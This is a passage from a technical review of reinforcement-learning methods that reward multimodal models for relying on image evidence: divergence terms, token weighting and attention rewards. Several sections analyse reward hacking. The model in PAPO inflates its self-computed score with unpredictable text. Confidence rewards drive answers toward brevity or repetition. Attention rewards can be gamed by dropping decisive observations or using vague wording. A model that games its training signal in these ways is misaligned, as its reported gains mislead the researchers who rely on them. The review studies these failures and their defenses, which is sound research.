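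Neither the main results nor the appendices of the PAPO paper include a test that changes the image so that a different answer becomes correct. The third condition for grounding, that the answer should follow such a change, is therefore untested for PAPO.

### Learning from the tokens that depend on the image

PAPO applies its term to every token, including words such as "the" that have little to do with the image. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more selective method, Visually-Perceptive Policy Optimization (VPPO). For each position in an answer, VPPO computes the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with the true image and with a copy in which each patch has a 50% chance of being blacked out. Most tokens score close to zero, and those with high scores are mainly numbers, geometric terms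 and logical connectives.

VPPO updates the model only on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores in each answer. It also multiplies each answer's advantage by a factor that starts at 0.9 and increases with the answer's average score.

VPPO's factor scales the advantage that comes from the correctness reward, whereas PAPO directly rewards a larger divergence. For example, if a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, a factor of 0.9 changes it to −0.52 and a factor of 1.1 changes it to −0.64. Training therefore discourages a wrong answer more strongly when it depends heavily on the image. VPPO is harder to exploit because a model cannot get a high reward just by reacting to masks.

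On eight benchmarks, average accuracy was higher with VPPO than with DAPO, at 57.5% versus 55.0% for the 7B model and 64.6% versus 63.5% for a 32B model. The paper's headline gain of 19.2% is in percentage points over the untrained 7B model, and most of it came from ordinary reinforcement learning.

Huang and colleagues also ran the kind of control that HINT and SCR failed. Keeping only the selection of tokens, without the factor on the advantage, they compared different ways of choosing which tokens to learn from:

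| Tokens used for updates | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All tokens (DAPO) | 55.0 |
| Random 40% | 54.8 |
| 40% with the highest entropy | 55.7 |
| 40% with the highest divergence | 57.1 |

Selecting tokens at random gained nothing, so the benefit does not come merely from updating on fewer tokens. The experiment shows that the divergence identifies tokens that are useful to learn from. But these include connectives such as "since" and "therefore", where the model may be learning to reason better, so the gain does not establish that the trained model reads image details more accurately.

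### Weighting tokens instead of selecting them

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, replaced VPPO's all-or-nothing selection with a sliding scale. Their method, Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization (PGPO), does not alter the picture. It blocks the model's attention to all the image tokens but leaves them in place, so that the positions of the words stay the same. It then computes the KL divergence S between the predictions with and without access to the image, and rescales log(1 + S) within each answer to a score I between 0 and 1. Each token's weight is:

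w = I / 0.4 if I is below 0.4

w = 1 + 2 · (I − 0.4) / 0.6 otherwise

A token with a score of 0.1 has a weight of 0.25, and a token with a score of 1 has a weight of 3. PGPO then rescales the weights to average 1 across the answer and multiplies the answer's advantage by them. The total credit stays the same, but more of it goes to tokens that depend on the image.

A simpler score would be the reduction in entropy, or how much more certain the image makes the model. Ye and colleagues reject this because an image can change a model's answer without making it more certain. Suppose a model asked for the color of a banana gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1 without the photograph, and a photograph of an unripe banana reverses these probabilities. The entropy is 0.33 nats in both cases, so the difference is zero, while the KL divergence is 1.76 nats. They also reject it because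 the entropy difference, unlike the KL divergence, can be negative when an image makes the model less certain, and negative scores would complicate the weighting.

In practice, PGPO estimates the divergence from the single token the model chose, using PAPO's expression with the ratio r inverted. Averaged over the model's own choices, this estimate equals the KL divergence exactly. In the banana example, "green" scores 1.31 and "yellow", which the photograph contradicts, scores 5.80. This can help when the answer is marked wrong, because most of the penalty then falls on "yellow", but it also shows that a high score does not mean the image supported the word.

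One of Huang and colleagues' experiments suggests that this matters. When they scored each token by how much the image raised its probability, which would put "yellow" at the bottom of the ranking, average accuracy fell to 50.3%, well below DAPO's. They attribute the drop to the score considering only the chosen token, but PGPO's estimate does the same and works well. Perhaps training needs the tokens that the image makes less likely as well as those it makes more likely. *PRPO* (2026) addresses a different concern about VPPO, that relying on a single score risks amplifying noise, by combining two measures to filter the noise out.

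Ye and colleagues provide evidence that the divergence is related to image content. In 5,000 photo captions by the 3B model, objects that were in the picture had higher divergence scores on average than objects the model had made up. Words that GPT-5 judged impossible to infer without the image also scored higher than other words. These are averages over untrained behavior, so they support using the divergence as a rough guide to individual tokens, but they don't prove that an answer is grounded. The scores also rose faster under PGPO than under DAPO during training. Ye and colleagues interpret this as better perception, but a rise in sensitivity can't establish that by itself.

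The 7B model trained with PGPO averaged 54.7%, compared with 52.7% for DAPO and 54.1% for VPPO. PGPO's headline gain of 18.7% is again in percentage points over the untrained model. Its gain over DAPO depends on the settings. On MathVerse, the 3B model scored 62.1% with the chosen threshold of 0.4 but 56.1% with a threshold of 0.6, below DAPO's 58.8%.

### How far the accuracy gains support better use of evidence

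Other teams have also trained models with these methods, which gives a better idea of how large the gains are. Cho, Park and Park (*Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, 2026) trained models with PAPO and VPPO on a set of geometry problems, using the same settings as for their own method, MSPO. The table compares average accuracies in percent. The benchmarks differ between papers, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

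| Comparison published with | Model size | Baseline | PAPO | VPPO | PGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPO (DAPO with entropy penalty) | 7B | 62.3 | 63.2 | – | – |
| VPPO (DAPO) | 7B | 55.0 | 55.3 | 57.5 | – |
| PGPO (DAPO) | 7B | 52.7 | 53.6 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| PGPO (DAPO) | 3B | 43.8 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 46.0 |
| MSPO (GRPO) | 7B | 42.0 | 41.1 | 42.0 | – |
| MSPO (GRPO) | 3B | 35.2 | 35.5 | 35.4 | – |

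In this table, PAPO's advantage at 7B is never more than 0.9 points, and in one comparison it does worse than the baseline. In its own paper, it gained 2.9 points over ordinary GRPO. Each new method does best in its own paper, which is common when researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. VPPO's lead over PAPO in the second row is also partly due to training with eight answers per question, while PAPO used five. With five, VPPO averaged 56.5%. The results from Cho and colleagues come from a short training run that adjusted only small add-on modules, so they may understate what PAPO and VPPO can do.

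All these papers average over several benchmarks, and the PAPO, VPPO and PGPO papers also average over eight sampled answers per question. Averaging reduces scoring noise but not the variation between training runs, which could matter when the gains are only a point or two.

Even a reliable gain would have more than one possible explanation. To solve a geometry problem, a model must read the diagram, choose the right theorem and do the arithmetic, and improvement at any of these steps raises accuracy. PAPO also includes entropy penalties that stabilize training, and more stable training improves all three steps. The larger gains on diagram-heavy problems and VPPO's success over random token selection both suggest better reading, but neither result separates it from the other explanations.

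MSPO tests more directly whether the model reads the image. It trains the part of the model that processes images by rewarding correct answers to separate questions about visible facts, such as the length marked on a line. Unlike a divergence, this reward depends on what the image shows. MSPO averaged 37.2% at 3B and 44.0% at 7B, about two points above GRPO at both sizes. The comparison is not entirely fair to the other methods, since MSPO needs a list of questions and correct answers for every training image.

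A test could separate reading from reasoning by changing one number in a diagram and checking whether the answer changes to match. DynaMath, a benchmark used for both VPPO and PGPO, comes close because it generates many variants of each problem with different numbers or graphs. VPPO raised average accuracy on it from 66.6% to 68.1%, but an average doesn't show whether the model's answers tracked the changes between variants. Ye and colleagues used only one variant of each problem.

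## What happens when a policy is trained hard on a score it computes itself?

PAPO can collapse if the weight on its divergence term is too high. Accuracy then falls, and the model fills its answers with unrelated text. The divergence is computed from the trained model's own probabilities, so each update changes both the model's answers and the probabilities that determine their score. A divergence of 0.5 nats at step 10 is therefore not directly comparable to the same value at step 200, whereas a program that checks answers against a key applies the same standard throughout training.

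### Four routes to a wider gap

The gap between a model's predictions with and without the image can grow in four ways, and only one of them is better use of the evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.8 with the image and 0.6 with the image masked.

| Change in the model | Probability with the image | Probability with the image masked | KL divergence (nats) |
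|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Reads the image better | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Predicts worse when the image is masked | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Becomes more confident everywhere | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.19 |

Reading the image better and predicting worse when it is masked raise the score by the same amount, but the worse predictions don't change how the model behaves on real images. In the last row, the model has doubled its log-odds in both conditions without learning anything new about the image. Greater confidence raises the divergence even more when the image and the prior favor different answers. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.8 with the image and 0.4 with it masked, doubling the log-odds raises the divergence from 0.33 to 0.91.

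The fourth route is to change what the model writes. PAPO averages its term over the tokens of an answer. If 5 tokens in a 100-token solution score 1 nat each and the rest score zero, the average is 0.05. Replacing 15 connecting words with more numbers copied from the diagram would raise the average to 0.20 if those numbers also scored 1 nat each, even if the final answer stayed the same.

Unusual words can gain the most in relative probability, because a token with a probability of 0.001 when the image is masked can become up to 1,000 times as likely when the image is visible.

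### Which routes the optimizer can take

PAPO's score for one token is r − log r − 1, where r is the token's probability with the image divided by its probability with the masked image. Its gradient is:

(r − 1) · ( ∇ log p(token | image) − ∇ log p(token | masked image) )

When r is above 1, training on this term makes the token more likely with the image and less likely without it. The second effect directly worsens the masked predictions. When r is below 1, both effects reverse, so the gap widens in the other direction. Both effects occur in the objective that Wang and colleagues published, because both probabilities depend on the parameters being trained.

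The code works differently by default. MikeWangWZHL (2025) explains in *PAPO*, the official code repository, that the update reuses stored probabilities for the masked image to save time, because recomputing them made no significant difference to performance. A switch turns recomputation on, but by default the stored probabilities are constants, so the second half of the gradient disappears. The remaining term, (r − 1) · ∇ log p(token | image), has the same form as a reinforcement learning update that gives each token a reward of r − 1. The masked predictions can still get worse, but only as a side effect of changing shared parameters.

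Putting the score in the GRPO reward, as *Evidence-RL* does, adds another safeguard, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and so cancels any change that raises every answer's score equally. If three answers score 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and worse masked predictions raise all three by 2, their advantages stay the same. Training therefore doesn't directly reinforce the worse masked predictions, but it does reinforce whichever sampled text has the widest gap, which leaves the fourth route open. Training with a loss that differentiates both branches can exploit all four routes.

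### How PAPO collapsed

Wang and colleagues trained the 3B model with different weights on the divergence term. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Weight | General tasks | Vision-dependent tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 51.9 | 43.0 | 47.9 |
| 0.005 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 48.6 |
| 0.01 | 52.5 | 45.2 | 49.3 |
| 0.02 | 53.4 | 45.6 | 49.9 |
| 0.04 | 31.2 | 38.3 | 34.4 |

Accuracy improved steadily up to a weight of 0.02, then fell by more than 15 points when the weight doubled to 0.04. It fell most on the general tasks, which depend less on the image. Entropy penalties did not prevent the collapse.

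The larger 7B model was more fragile. Without entropy penalties, it was stable at a weight of 0.01 but collapsed at 0.02. Blacking out the whole image made collapse happen sooner, perhaps because a completely black image is especially easy to recognize. Removing the penalty for moving away from the reference model also made training less stable, and a weight of 0.02 then caused collapse even with entropy penalties.

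*CFPO* shows a milder version of this pattern. It hides visual information inside the network by replacing the parts of the image that receive the most attention with an average of all the parts. With the reference penalty, its 3B model scored 55.3% at a weight of 0.02 and 55.1% at 0.03. Without the penalty, it scored 57.4% at 0.01 and 56.4% at 0.02. The choice of weight therefore affects results even when the method doesn't black out patches.

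Wang and colleagues compared the collapsed 7B model, trained at 0.02, with an ordinary GRPO model on geometry problems. The collapsed model often began with relevant reasoning and then drifted into unrelated words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini scored its responses about 18% lower on average for how well they addressed the question. The divergence also varied about 8.4 times as much from token to token. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit the term by writing highly unpredictable text.

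A benchmark average may not reveal that a policy has collapsed. One 7B run with a weak entropy penalty collapsed late in training but averaged 59.4%, above GRPO's 58.8%. It scored 92.5% on counting, compared with 89.8% for the best stable run, but scored below GRPO on most of the other benchmarks.

### The double entropy loss and other remedies

Wang and colleagues noticed that entropy rose during collapse, both with the full image and with the masked one. Their double entropy loss penalizes both. They compared it with three other remedies on the 7B model at a weight of 0.02:

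| Remedy | Effect on collapse | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger pull toward the reference model | Prevented | 60.4 |
| Entropy penalty with the full image | Prevented | 61.1 |
| Entropy penalty with the masked image | Delayed | – |
| Both entropy penalties | Prevented | 61.7 |

In the published objective, the entropy penalty on masked-image outputs opposes one way of widening the gap, which is to make an answer's tokens less likely when the image is masked. The divergence term lowers their masked log-probability with strength 0.02 · (r − 1), and the entropy penalty raises it with strength 0.05, so the two balance when r is 3.5. For tokens that depend more strongly on the image, r is higher and the divergence term outweighs the penalty.

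The full-image penalty may work mainly by slowing change. Wang and colleagues estimate entropy from the probabilities of tokens that the model itself sampled. Raising the log-probability of those tokens has no effect, on average, in the first update after sampling. Shah and colleagues show that a simple KL penalty placed in the loss fails to regularize a model for the same reason. On later updates, the full-image penalty pulls the policy back toward the version that generated the answers. A stronger pull toward the reference model, which also limits how far the policy moves, prevented collapse too.

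By default, the code treats the masked probabilities as stored constants, which would give the masked-image penalty no gradient and make the double loss equivalent to the single one. MikeWangWZHL reports that the double loss still improves slightly on the single loss with this default. If the published runs used it, the half-point difference between the two losses is probably ordinary variation between training runs, and the delay attributed to the masked-image penalty alone would also need another explanation.

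Other descriptions of the loss disagree with the original. *CFPO* says its entropy term encourages exploration, which normally means keeping entropy high. The documentation for Hugging Face's *PAPO Trainer*, an independent implementation, says the loss encourages low entropy with the original image but high entropy with the masked one. High entropy under masking would help widen the gap, which Wang and colleagues wanted to restrain.

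Hugging Face's default settings also look risky because they have no reference penalty and use a divergence weight of 0.1, ten times what Wang and colleagues recommend without that penalty. The default mask covers only 30% of the image, which should make the divergence smaller, but the weight still needs checking before a long run.

### Hacking or instability?

Wang and colleagues call the collapse "hacking". A model that successfully hacked the divergence term would increase its divergence while its answers got worse. But they report that the divergence fell sharply during the collapse, together with the reward for correct answers. The final model was doing badly by both standards. (The caption to their graph says that the "loss" drops. If the graph plots the negative of the divergence, as a quantity to be minimized, then the divergence actually rose, but their text says that it fell.)

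The published formula could make training unstable even if the model never learned to exploit it. Suppose the image makes a token 100 times as likely. At a weight of 0.02, the divergence term raises that token's log-probability with a strength of 0.02 × 99, or 1.98. This is more than the advantage of 1.73 that GRPO gives the only correct answer in a group of four, and GRPO's clipping rule does not apply to the divergence term. A larger ratio also strengthens the update, which can increase the ratio further.

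Inverting the ratio, as PGPO does, would reduce the push on this token from 1.98 to about 0.02. However, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that although this standard estimator's value is right on average, its gradient is not.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found severe instability and sudden jumps in the gradient when diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many tokens at once, were trained with the standard estimator. Training was smooth with an estimator based on the squared log-ratio. That training was meant to keep a divergence small, so it would normally pull a large ratio back. PAPO increases the divergence, so it lacks this correction.

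Ordinary instability is also consistent with the other warning signs. The share of tokens hitting GRPO's upper clipping limit rose during the collapse, which suggests that the policy was changing too fast. Collapse alone is not evidence of gaming, because the 7B model trained with DAPO collapsed without any divergence term.

The unrelated text does suggest some exploitation, because the ratio can grow most on unpredictable tokens. The two explanations are compatible. Training may have begun to favor such tokens, and the resulting large updates may then have damaged the model so badly that even the divergence fell. To separate the explanations, researchers could repeat the run with a more stable estimator and track the divergence and accuracy at every step. Divergence that kept rising while accuracy fell would be clear evidence of hacking.

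### How rewards for confidence fail

Confidence rewards are a useful comparison because they also come from the trained model's own probabilities. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on math problems without an answer key. They used four measures of confidence as rewards, and a fifth reward based on agreement between sampled answers.

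| Reward | Formula in words | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of all tokens in the answer | Very short answers | Each extra token lowers the product |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the tokens in the answer | Repetition | Repeated text is easy to predict |
| Token-level entropy | Average certainty about the next token, measured by negative entropy | Repetition | Repeated text makes the next token more certain |
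| Self-certainty | Average KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's predictions | Slow decline | The chosen token's own probability has little direct weight |
| Majority voting | 1 if the final answer is the most common one in the group, otherwise 0 | Slow decline | The wording of the solution doesn't affect the score |

When the reward is the product of the token probabilities, a model can raise it by writing less. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for 10 tokens but only 0.00003 for 100. Averaging the log-probabilities instead removes the direct penalty on length, but the model can then raise its reward by padding. If a 100-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.3, adding 100 repeated tokens at −0.01 each raises the average to about −0.16.

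Majority voting avoids both problems but still reinforces whatever the model already believes. If p is the probability of the most common answer, fully optimizing the reward in one round would change it to:

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. With β = 1, a probability of 0.4 becomes 0.64 after one round and 0.83 after two. Real updates move only part of the way, but He and colleagues proved that the probability approaches 1 if the same answer stays in the majority and each update makes it more likely. The formula is the same for right and wrong answers. In a separate experiment, they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy. Whether its most likely answer was correct changed in only three cases.

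Majority voting also produced a clear sign of hacking that is missing from PAPO. Accuracy at first rose as fast as with an answer key, but later fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. tuned the training settings extensively, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The formula alone doesn't determine how a model fails. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model on programming problems with four confidence rewards. All four average over tokens, so none directly penalizes length. Yet within 100 steps, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while a model trained with GRPO on test results still produced responses of about 5,300. Responses also became more repetitive. Self-certainty, one of the slowest to decline in He and colleagues' experiments, declined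 most severely here.

One possible explanation is that a model can improve an average by dropping uncertain passages or adding predictable ones. Jin and colleagues' model began with long chains of reasoning, so it had many uncertain passages to drop. The formula determines which shortcuts raise the score, but the starting model and the task affect which one the model learns.

Confidence rewards drive entropy down, but when PAPO collapsed, its entropy rose with both the full and the masked image. If the model is equally certain of the same answer in both conditions, the divergence is zero, so certainty alone doesn't increase PAPO's term. The divergence can grow larger when the text is hard to predict without the image.

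### Defenses and their limits

The most direct protection is to make credit for input sensitivity depend on correctness. PAPO rewards correct answers, but it adds the divergence term whether or not the answer is right, so a large enough weight on that term can outweigh correctness. *ASTERISM* (2026), which trains models to use several images at once, adds no extra loss or reward. It instead uses dependence on the images to adjust GRPO's advantages, much as Huang and colleagues do in VPPO. If every answer in a group is wrong, the group therefore gets no credit for depending on the images. However, a correct guess can still get extra credit for a spurious reaction to the mask.

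A frozen copy of the model could compute the score instead, using the probabilities it assigns to the policy's answers with and without the image. The policy could then no longer raise its score by worsening its own masked predictions or by becoming more confident everywhere. But it could still write text whose probability under the copy depends heavily on the image, and the score might not reward details that only the improved policy could read.

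Wang and colleagues did not test a frozen scorer. They prevented collapse by pulling the policy more strongly toward a frozen reference model, but this restrained the policy's behavior, and the policy still computed its own score. The masked probabilities stored in PAPO's code are only a partial substitute for a frozen scorer, because the code refreshes them with each new batch of answers.

Bounding the score limits how much one token can contribute. For example, if the log-ratio is capped at 2, increasing r beyond about 7.4 earns no extra reward. This should reduce instability, but it doesn't make the score a measure of grounding. The model that detects masking without counting wheels could still reach the cap. He and colleagues' results also show that a bound is not enough. Majority voting gives a reward of only 0 or 1, and the probability reward can't exceed 1, yet both eventually failed.

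Early stopping can preserve gains made before a collapse. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the token-level entropy reward reached 16.6% accuracy on a coding benchmark at step 30, compared with 15.4% for GRPO at step 100, and then declined. They recommend using confidence rewards only early in training. But choosing when to stop requires a measure of accuracy that does not come from the model, and the early gains may not help further training. In the same experiments, confidence training followed by GRPO was not significantly better than GRPO from the start.

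## Does rewarding attention to the right region change what the model looks at?

A divergence score can show that an answer depends on the image, but not on which part. Several groups have therefore rewarded models for attending to particular regions, usually ones people have marked as relevant. These methods use attention weights. The earlier methods HINT and SCR used gradients for a similar purpose, and they worked just as well with random cues.

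### Tracing the image through the reasoning

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, wanted a map that covers both the answer and the reasoning before it. Each attention head transforms the vectors of earlier tokens and adds a weighted sum of them to the state that predicts the next word. Because these additions form a sum, one can work out how much each image patch p contributed directly to a word's logit:

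c(p) = Σ α · (W h) · e, summed over all heads in all layers

where α is the head's attention weight on the patch, h the patch's internal vector, W the head's transformation of that vector, and e the direction that raises the word's logit. A patch that receives a lot of attention but carries nothing in favor of the word gets a low score. The map leaves out negative contributions.

Words in the answer can also attend to the image directly, bypassing the reasoning. To exclude this, Gong and colleagues replace α with a product of two weights. If an answer word puts 0.5 of its attention on a reasoning word, and that reasoning word put 0.2 of its own on a patch, the patch gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 from this path. The patch's total weight is the sum over all reasoning words. The reward is the share of the resulting map that falls inside a human-drawn box around the relevant region. Training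 adds this to the rewards for a correct answer and the required format.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their map may not be the most faithful one available. It ignores indirect effects, and they chose it partly for speed, because it needs no extra run of the model. It did well in a deletion test on photo captions, which scored the likelihood of the model's caption from 0 with a blank image to 100 with the full image. Removing the 5% of pixels that the map ranked highest lowered the score to 71, while removing the pixels with the most raw attention lowered it only to 84. But the test used a model that had not yet been trained on the map, and Dembinsky and colleagues found that such training can make maps less accurate.

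Training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 questions with the map reward raised the share of the map inside the box from 19.3% to 30.1%, while the same training without that reward raised it to 25.3%. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5% higher with the map reward than without it. Training on the map reward alone, with no reward for correct answers, came within 0.6% of the full method. A correct box therefore seems about as useful a training signal as a correct answer, at least for a model that has already learned to reason from worked examples.

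Gong and colleagues also added noise to the foreground or background of test images and measured accuracy. In their table, accuracy rises as the foreground noise gets stronger, so the middle two columns are probably in the wrong order. If so, light foreground noise lowered accuracy by 16.4 points for the trained model and 10.0 for the original, and light background noise lowered it by 8.0 points for the trained model and 6.9 for the original. The trained model therefore depended more on the foreground but no less on the background, although the paper reports that it had a smaller drop than the original under background noise. This test is better evidence than the map because it measures behavior, but it compares the trained model with the original, so some of the change may come from the rest of the training.

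### Rewarding attention to what the model mentions

A box fixed in advance may rule out other good ways of reaching the answer. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, instead reward a model for attending to whatever objects it mentions. Their method, Self-Saliency, scores each sampled answer as follows:

1. Split the reasoning into sentences and keep those that a classifier labels as observations about the image.
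2. Use a separate object detector to find the things that each sentence mentions.
3. Record how much attention each image patch receives while the model writes the sentence. This uses only two heads in layer 22 of 36, the two whose scores best predicted correct answers in the original model.
4. Divide the average attention on the patches showing those objects by the highest attention on any single patch.

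The attention reward has a weight of 0.4, while the two correctness rewards and the format reward each have a weight of 1. Berger and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, first on worked examples and then with GRPO. They tested it on 25 benchmarks and reran earlier methods from the same starting point.

| Training | Region rewarded | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 61.1 |
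| Worked examples only | – | 62.7 |
| GRPO without an attention reward | – | 63.5 |
| Saliency-R1 | Human-drawn box | 63.6 |
| Control | Fixed rectangle in the center | 63.4 |
| Control | Objects named in the question | 63.3 |
| Self-Saliency | Objects named in the reasoning | 64.3 |

Self-Saliency scored 0.8 points higher on average than the same training without the attention reward, and it did better on 16 of the 25 benchmarks. One of the largest gains was on SalBench, a test of finding the odd one out among similar items, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 64.7%. The published error bars do not cover variation between training runs.

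Performance got worse on HallusionBench, a test of hallucination and visual illusions. The original model scored 63.2%, and the score fell to 59.7% after training on the worked examples, 57.1% after GRPO and 55.7% with the attention reward. The reward accounts for only 1.4 points of the fall, which is within the margin of error. But if the reward had taught the model to rely on the image, one might expect the score to recover from the earlier training, and it did not.

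The central rectangle produced no gain, so Self-Saliency passes the kind of control that HINT failed. The other rows give less support to rewarding attention to the evidence. Neither human-drawn boxes, which mark the evidence by design, nor objects named in the question, which often include it, raised the mean score by more than 0.1 points. The comparison is slightly unfair to Saliency-R1, because Berger and colleagues tuned the weight of their own reward but not the weight of Saliency-R1's. Still, the only target that clearly helped was one that the model could change by writing different text.

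### Did the attention move, or the text?

A model can make its attention and its text match by changing either one. On 100 held-out questions, Berger and colleagues compared the model before and after GRPO. Its reasoning shrank from 230 tokens to 150, and the objects it mentioned covered larger regions of the image.

To isolate changes in attention, Berger and colleagues gave both versions of the model the same 200 pieces of reasoning, 100 written by each, and recorded where each version attended. In the two rewarded heads, the share of attention on the mentioned objects was 0.462 both before and after training. Averaged over all the heads in the layer, the share rose from 0.612 to 0.621, a statistically significant but tiny increase. They conclude that training mainly changed the text to fit the model's existing attention.

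This result is unsurprising, because a score in the reward reinforces high-scoring text and does not adjust attention directly. Attention can still shift, but only as a side effect of the changes training made to weights that help determine it.

The "before" model in this comparison had trained only on worked examples, so the shorter reasoning could come from GRPO in general rather than from the attention reward. Comparing the attention-reward model with the GRPO model trained without that reward would settle this.

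The score can also rise without any more attention to the objects. In all four models that Berger and colleagues examined, attention was denser along the border of the image than in the center, and one corner patch of Qwen3-VL-8B received 6.6 times as much attention as the average patch. Suppose the objects' patches receive 0.002 of the attention each and the corner receives 0.02, for a score of 0.1. Halving the attention on the corner doubles the score to 0.2, wherever the freed attention goes. During training, attention in the two heads did shift away from the corners, but mostly to the rest of the border, where people seldom draw boxes.

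If the reward divides by the average attention over the image instead of the peak, the model can't raise it just by flattening the peak. Training with that version scored 63.2, slightly below training without any attention reward. The gain therefore depends on a detail of the reward that has little to do with evidence, though this doesn't prove that the gain came from flattening the peak, since the two versions differ in other ways too.

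### Gaming, or saying only what was seen?

A model can improve by adapting its text to its attention. It may make fewer things up if it stops describing objects it barely attended to, and shorter reasoning gives it fewer chances to go wrong. The higher benchmark scores are some evidence of this improvement, because the attention reward does not measure accuracy.

But the same reward can encourage evasive answers. It is averaged over the observations in an answer, so dropping the lowest-scoring one raises the reward. If three sentences score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, deleting the last raises the average from 0.2 to 0.25, even if that sentence contained the detail needed to answer the question. Vague wording may also help, since "the street" covers more of the image than "the license plate" and may include patches near the border that already receive a lot of attention. The reward also doesn't depend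 on whether a sentence describes an object correctly. "The car on the left is red" can score just as well when the car is blue, because the detector finds the car either way.

Whether the adaptation is legitimate therefore depends on which observations the model drops and whether the remaining ones are true. Dropping claims it could not support makes its reasoning a more accurate account of what it used, but dropping small, decisive details only makes the reward easier to earn. Berger and colleagues measured text length and region size, neither of which distinguishes these cases. In either case, the reward changed what the model mentions far more than where it looks.

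### Perceiving the evidence and using it

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) checks the content of the reasoning more directly. Its training has two stages. In the first, the model processes a special marker before it starts to reason, and a term in the loss pushes that marker to put 80% of its attention inside boxes around the evidence. The second stage uses reinforcement learning:

1. Mask the boxed regions and compute, for each token in a sampled answer, the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without them.
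2. Treat the tokens with high divergence as dependent on the image.
3. Divide their average attention to the image by the average for the other tokens.
4. Give an extra reward if this ratio exceeds 2 and the final answer is correct.

Like VPPO, the method uses divergence to find the words where the image matters. It then rewards attention at those words only when the answer is correct. *GRIT* (2026) also gives its attention reward only for correct answers, so that strong attention cannot compensate for a mistake. A correct guess can still earn the reward. Because the score in *Faithful-MR1* is a ratio, a model can also raise it by attending less to the image at other words.

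On seven benchmarks, a 7B model averaged 47.9% with GRPO and 51.3% with the full method. Of that 3.4-point gain, training on the first-stage examples without the marker accounts for 0.7 points, the marker for 0.6 and the attention reward for 2.1. On DynaMath, the model got all ten variants of a problem right 22.2% of the time with GRPO, 24.2% with the marker and 26.8% with both stages. This all-ten score is more informative than an average because a model that gives one habitual answer fails when a variant changes the right answer, though better arithmetic would also raise the score.

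Weighting the attention reward too heavily was harmful. *Faithful-MR1* also reports how much of a 3B model's average DynaMath accuracy remains when a question counts only if the model answers all ten variants correctly. This share was 36.1% with no attention reward and 37.7% with a reward weight of 0.1, but it fell below 36.1% with a weight of 1.

To separate perceiving evidence from using it, *Faithful-MR1* used Gemini 3 Flash to list the facts needed to solve 788 diagram problems. Gemini then judged whether each response stated each fact correctly, and whether the solution relied on it without contradicting it later. In one failure, a model correctly read an angle as 55° but then used 125° in its calculation. The second-to-last column shows the product of the two published rates, which is the share of needed facts that a response both stated correctly and used.

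| Model | Facts stated correctly (%) | Stated facts then used (%) | Facts stated and used (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 7B model | 65.2 | 63.3 | 41.3 | 26.5 |
| VPPO | 65.1 | 62.9 | 40.9 | 41.9 |
| Vision-R1 | 70.2 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 41.4 |
| Vision-SR1 | 74.6 | 49.4 | 36.9 | 41.8 |
| Faithful-MR1 | 61.3 | 66.7 | 40.9 | 45.1 |

Vision-SR1, which trains on rewards for good descriptions of the image, stated the most facts but left half of them unused, so describing the evidence evidently doesn't ensure that a model uses it. *Faithful-MR1* argues that accuracy depends more directly on using facts than on stating them, but the table doesn't support this well. The original model used its stated facts at nearly the highest rate and got the fewest answers right.

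Faithful-MR1 used a higher share of the facts it stated, but it stated fewer, so the share of all needed facts that it both stated and used stayed at about 41%. Its responses also shrank from 401 tokens to 325. As with Self-Saliency, the training seems to have removed observations that the model was not using. That makes the reasoning tidier, but the large gain in accuracy must come from something else.

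### Training the attention itself

A method can move attention directly by putting the attention term in the loss, as the first stage of Faithful-MR1 does. *Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this during reinforcement learning. Its method, EASE, turns boxes around the evidence into a smooth target. For correct answers only, it penalizes the KL divergence between the model's attention over the image and that target. This penalty can move attention even if the text stays the same.

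EASE scored 2.5 to 3.1 points higher than DAPO on three models. When Berger and colleagues reran EASE with different data, the gap on natural-image benchmarks was similar, at 2.5 points, but part of it arose because DAPO made the model slightly worse. Across all 25 benchmarks, the model trained with EASE averaged 62.9, barely above its 62.7 before training. It did score 62.6% on HallusionBench, well above Self-Saliency's 55.7%.

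*Reinforced Attention Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains attention without bounding boxes. Its loss pulls the model's attention toward the pattern that accompanied a high-reward answer and pushes it away from the pattern that accompanied a failed one. The method beat GRPO on all eight image benchmarks. On a test of finding small details, it scored 73.3%, compared with 68.6% for GRPO and 70.7% for the original model, so part of its gain over GRPO comes from avoiding the drop that GRPO caused. Li and colleagues measure accuracy but do not check whether attention moves to the evidence.

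### What attention can stand in for

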